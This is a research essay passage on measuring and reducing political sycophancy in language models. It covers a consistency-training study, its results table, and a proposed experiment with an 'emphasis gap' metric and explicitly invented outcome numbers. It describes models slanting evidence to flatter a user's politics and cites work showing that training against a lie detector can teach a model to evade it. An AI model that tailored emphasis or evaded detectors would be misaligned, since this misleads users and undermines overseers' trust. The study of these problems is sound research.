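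Blinding requires removing every clue, which is harder for politics than for a heading. A question about "illegal immigrants" hints at the user's politics without stating an opinion, and rewriting it may change the question. In a related experiment on race and gender, the models wrote their own censored prompts, and GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18–33% of them and Qwen in 65–78%. Like consistency training, blinding can remove facts that should affect the answer.

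### Rewarding balance directly

The closest published work to a test of emphasis varies the political subject instead of the user. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares how models treat matched subjects on the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of criticisms of Christianity, but when asked for the same about Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered narrower criticisms of laws and movements.

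Phan and colleagues scored models on two scales. For "sentiment consistency", an AI judge checked both answers in a pair for uneven treatment, using a list of 38 techniques that includes cherry-picked facts, missing context and one-sided caveats. For "helpfulness consistency", the judge scored how directly each answer addressed the request. Together, the scales cover most of what selective emphasis means, but the requests in each pair differ in subject, not in who is asking.

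The researchers trained Qwen3 14B, an open model, on about 1,000 prompts, split between the two goals. For the sentiment goal, a judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer received little reward even if it was balanced.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
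|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |

This is good evidence that training can improve emphasis in long answers when the reward covers emphasis. The gain may be somewhat overstated because the judges in training and testing used the same list of techniques, although Phan and colleagues used different models for the two jobs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The trained model also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but that test mostly measures whether a model helps both sides equally, not how it slants its evidence.

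According to Phan and colleagues, a model rewarded only for symmetry would hedge every answer, and one rewarded only for helpfulness would adopt whatever slant the prompt invited. Their main results come from training on both goals together, so they don't show how strong these effects would be with either reward alone. In a smaller test that supports a trade-off between the two goals, adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude models raised sentiment consistency and lowered helpfulness consistency by about the same amount.

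More generally, training a model against a detector doesn't guarantee that it will stop the behaviour the detector is meant to catch. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with a lie detector can lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

This work can't show whether penalising only contradictions pushes models to tailor by emphasis instead, because the training also rewards balanced emphasis directly. The experiments also never vary the user. Phan and colleagues suggest extending the method to sycophancy by using one sample answer that flatters the user's opinion and another that contradicts it, but they haven't run that experiment.

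### The missing experiment

A limited search of preprints found no study that varied who was asking and scored the emphasis of long answers before and after consistency training or a contradiction penalty. Several come near:

- The Meta researchers behind *From Preference Data to Personalization* graded free-form answers after reward training, on a scale that registers omissions, but their training included no penalty on contradictions.
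- *SWAY* proposes training models on pairs of prompts that presuppose opposite opinions, but only as a next step.
- *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) sets out to make political answers more even-handed by labelling the editorial slant of training examples. It tests the result with Anthropic's paired prompts, which don't vary the user.

The experiment would train three copies of one instruction-tuned model, using the same preference training, prompts and reward model for each. One copy would get nothing else, one would also get a contradiction penalty, and one would also learn to match its whole clean answer through bias-augmented training. An instruction-tuned model is the right starting point because sycophancy is already substantial at that stage, and because Africa and Mani's base models behaved so differently from their instruction-tuned ones.

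For the contradiction penalty, the model would answer each question once for a conservative user and once for a liberal one. If $s$ is the reward model's score, and $K$ the number of conflicting claims between the answers $y_c$ and $y_l$, the training would maximise

$$s(y_c) + s(y_l) - \lambda\,K(y_c, y_l)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives preference training alone. Testing several values above zero would show whether the effect on emphasis grows with the penalty. Before training, the researchers should check that the reward model gives accurate but slanted answers slightly higher scores than balanced ones. If it doesn't, there is no pressure for the penalty to redirect, and the experiment can't test displacement.

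The main measure would be an emphasis gap, calculated from a list of relevant facts agreed before training. Give each fact a sign, $s_i = +1$ if conservatives would welcome it and $-1$ if liberals would. Let $c_i$ and $l_i$ be the shares of answers to conservative and liberal users that include it. With $n$ facts,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(c_i - l_i)$$

The jobs-first and incomes-first answers on the minimum wage have a gap of 4/6, or 0.67. Random differences between answers cancel out on average, so a model that doesn't tailor should score about zero. A list of facts doesn't capture order or tone, so the researchers would also need a classifier to predict the user's politics, retrained on each copy's final answers.

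Researchers should calculate the gap over all pairs of answers, including pairs that contradict each other. Suppose that preference training alone produces 30% of pairs with both a reversed claim and slanted evidence, 20% with slanted evidence only, and 50% balanced. The penalty then removes every reversal but leaves the evidence unchanged. Among pairs without a contradiction, the slanted share would rise from 29% to 50%, which looks like displacement. Among all pairs it would stay at 50%, and the slant would be residue, because users still get the same evidence as before.

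The test questions should be disputed ones on topics that the training left out. The cues should vary too, since Fu and colleagues found that resistance to stated opinions didn't carry over to identity cues. One way to present the cues is in a user profile placed directly before the question. When the Meta researchers tried this across 14 models, it raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points, more than any other context they tested. A long passage of unrelated text lowered agreement slightly, so such a passage would be a useful control.

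The table shows what each outcome would look like, with invented numbers.

| Training | Pairs with a reversed claim | Gap under displacement | Gap under residue | Gap under spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training alone | 20% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| With a contradiction penalty | 5% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| With whole-answer matching | 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Whole-answer matching should lower the gap in all three cases, so it also checks that the experiment works. If even the copy trained this way keeps a gap of 0.30, an unchanged gap under the penalty might only mean that the training was too weak or the measure too crude. The researchers would also have to score how balanced each copy's answers are, because a model can reach a gap of zero by giving everyone the same slant.

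There is some reason to expect some tailoring to remain after consistency training. Yang and colleagues tracked several kinds of sycophancy through the stages of training. Validating the user and avoiding direct advice both rose sharply with instruction tuning. Accepting the user's framing of a question was already common in pretrained models, and in most of them it stayed about as common afterwards. Tailoring by emphasis is more like accepting a user's framing than like validating them, so it may also change little in later training. However, none of those stages penalised contradictions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

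A fall in the gap could also be misleading, because an answer with no facts has a gap of zero. The researchers should therefore count refusals and the definite claims in each answer, and treat a fall in the gap as spillover only if the answers remain as informative as before.

Residue is the hardest outcome to establish, because a small experiment will often find no significant difference even when one exists. If half of the pairs are slanted under preference training alone, an experiment needs about 1,600 independent pairs for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. Repeated training runs matter as much as the number of questions. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the effects varied so much between runs that the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so each of the three kinds of training would need at least five runs, the number they gave most of their models.
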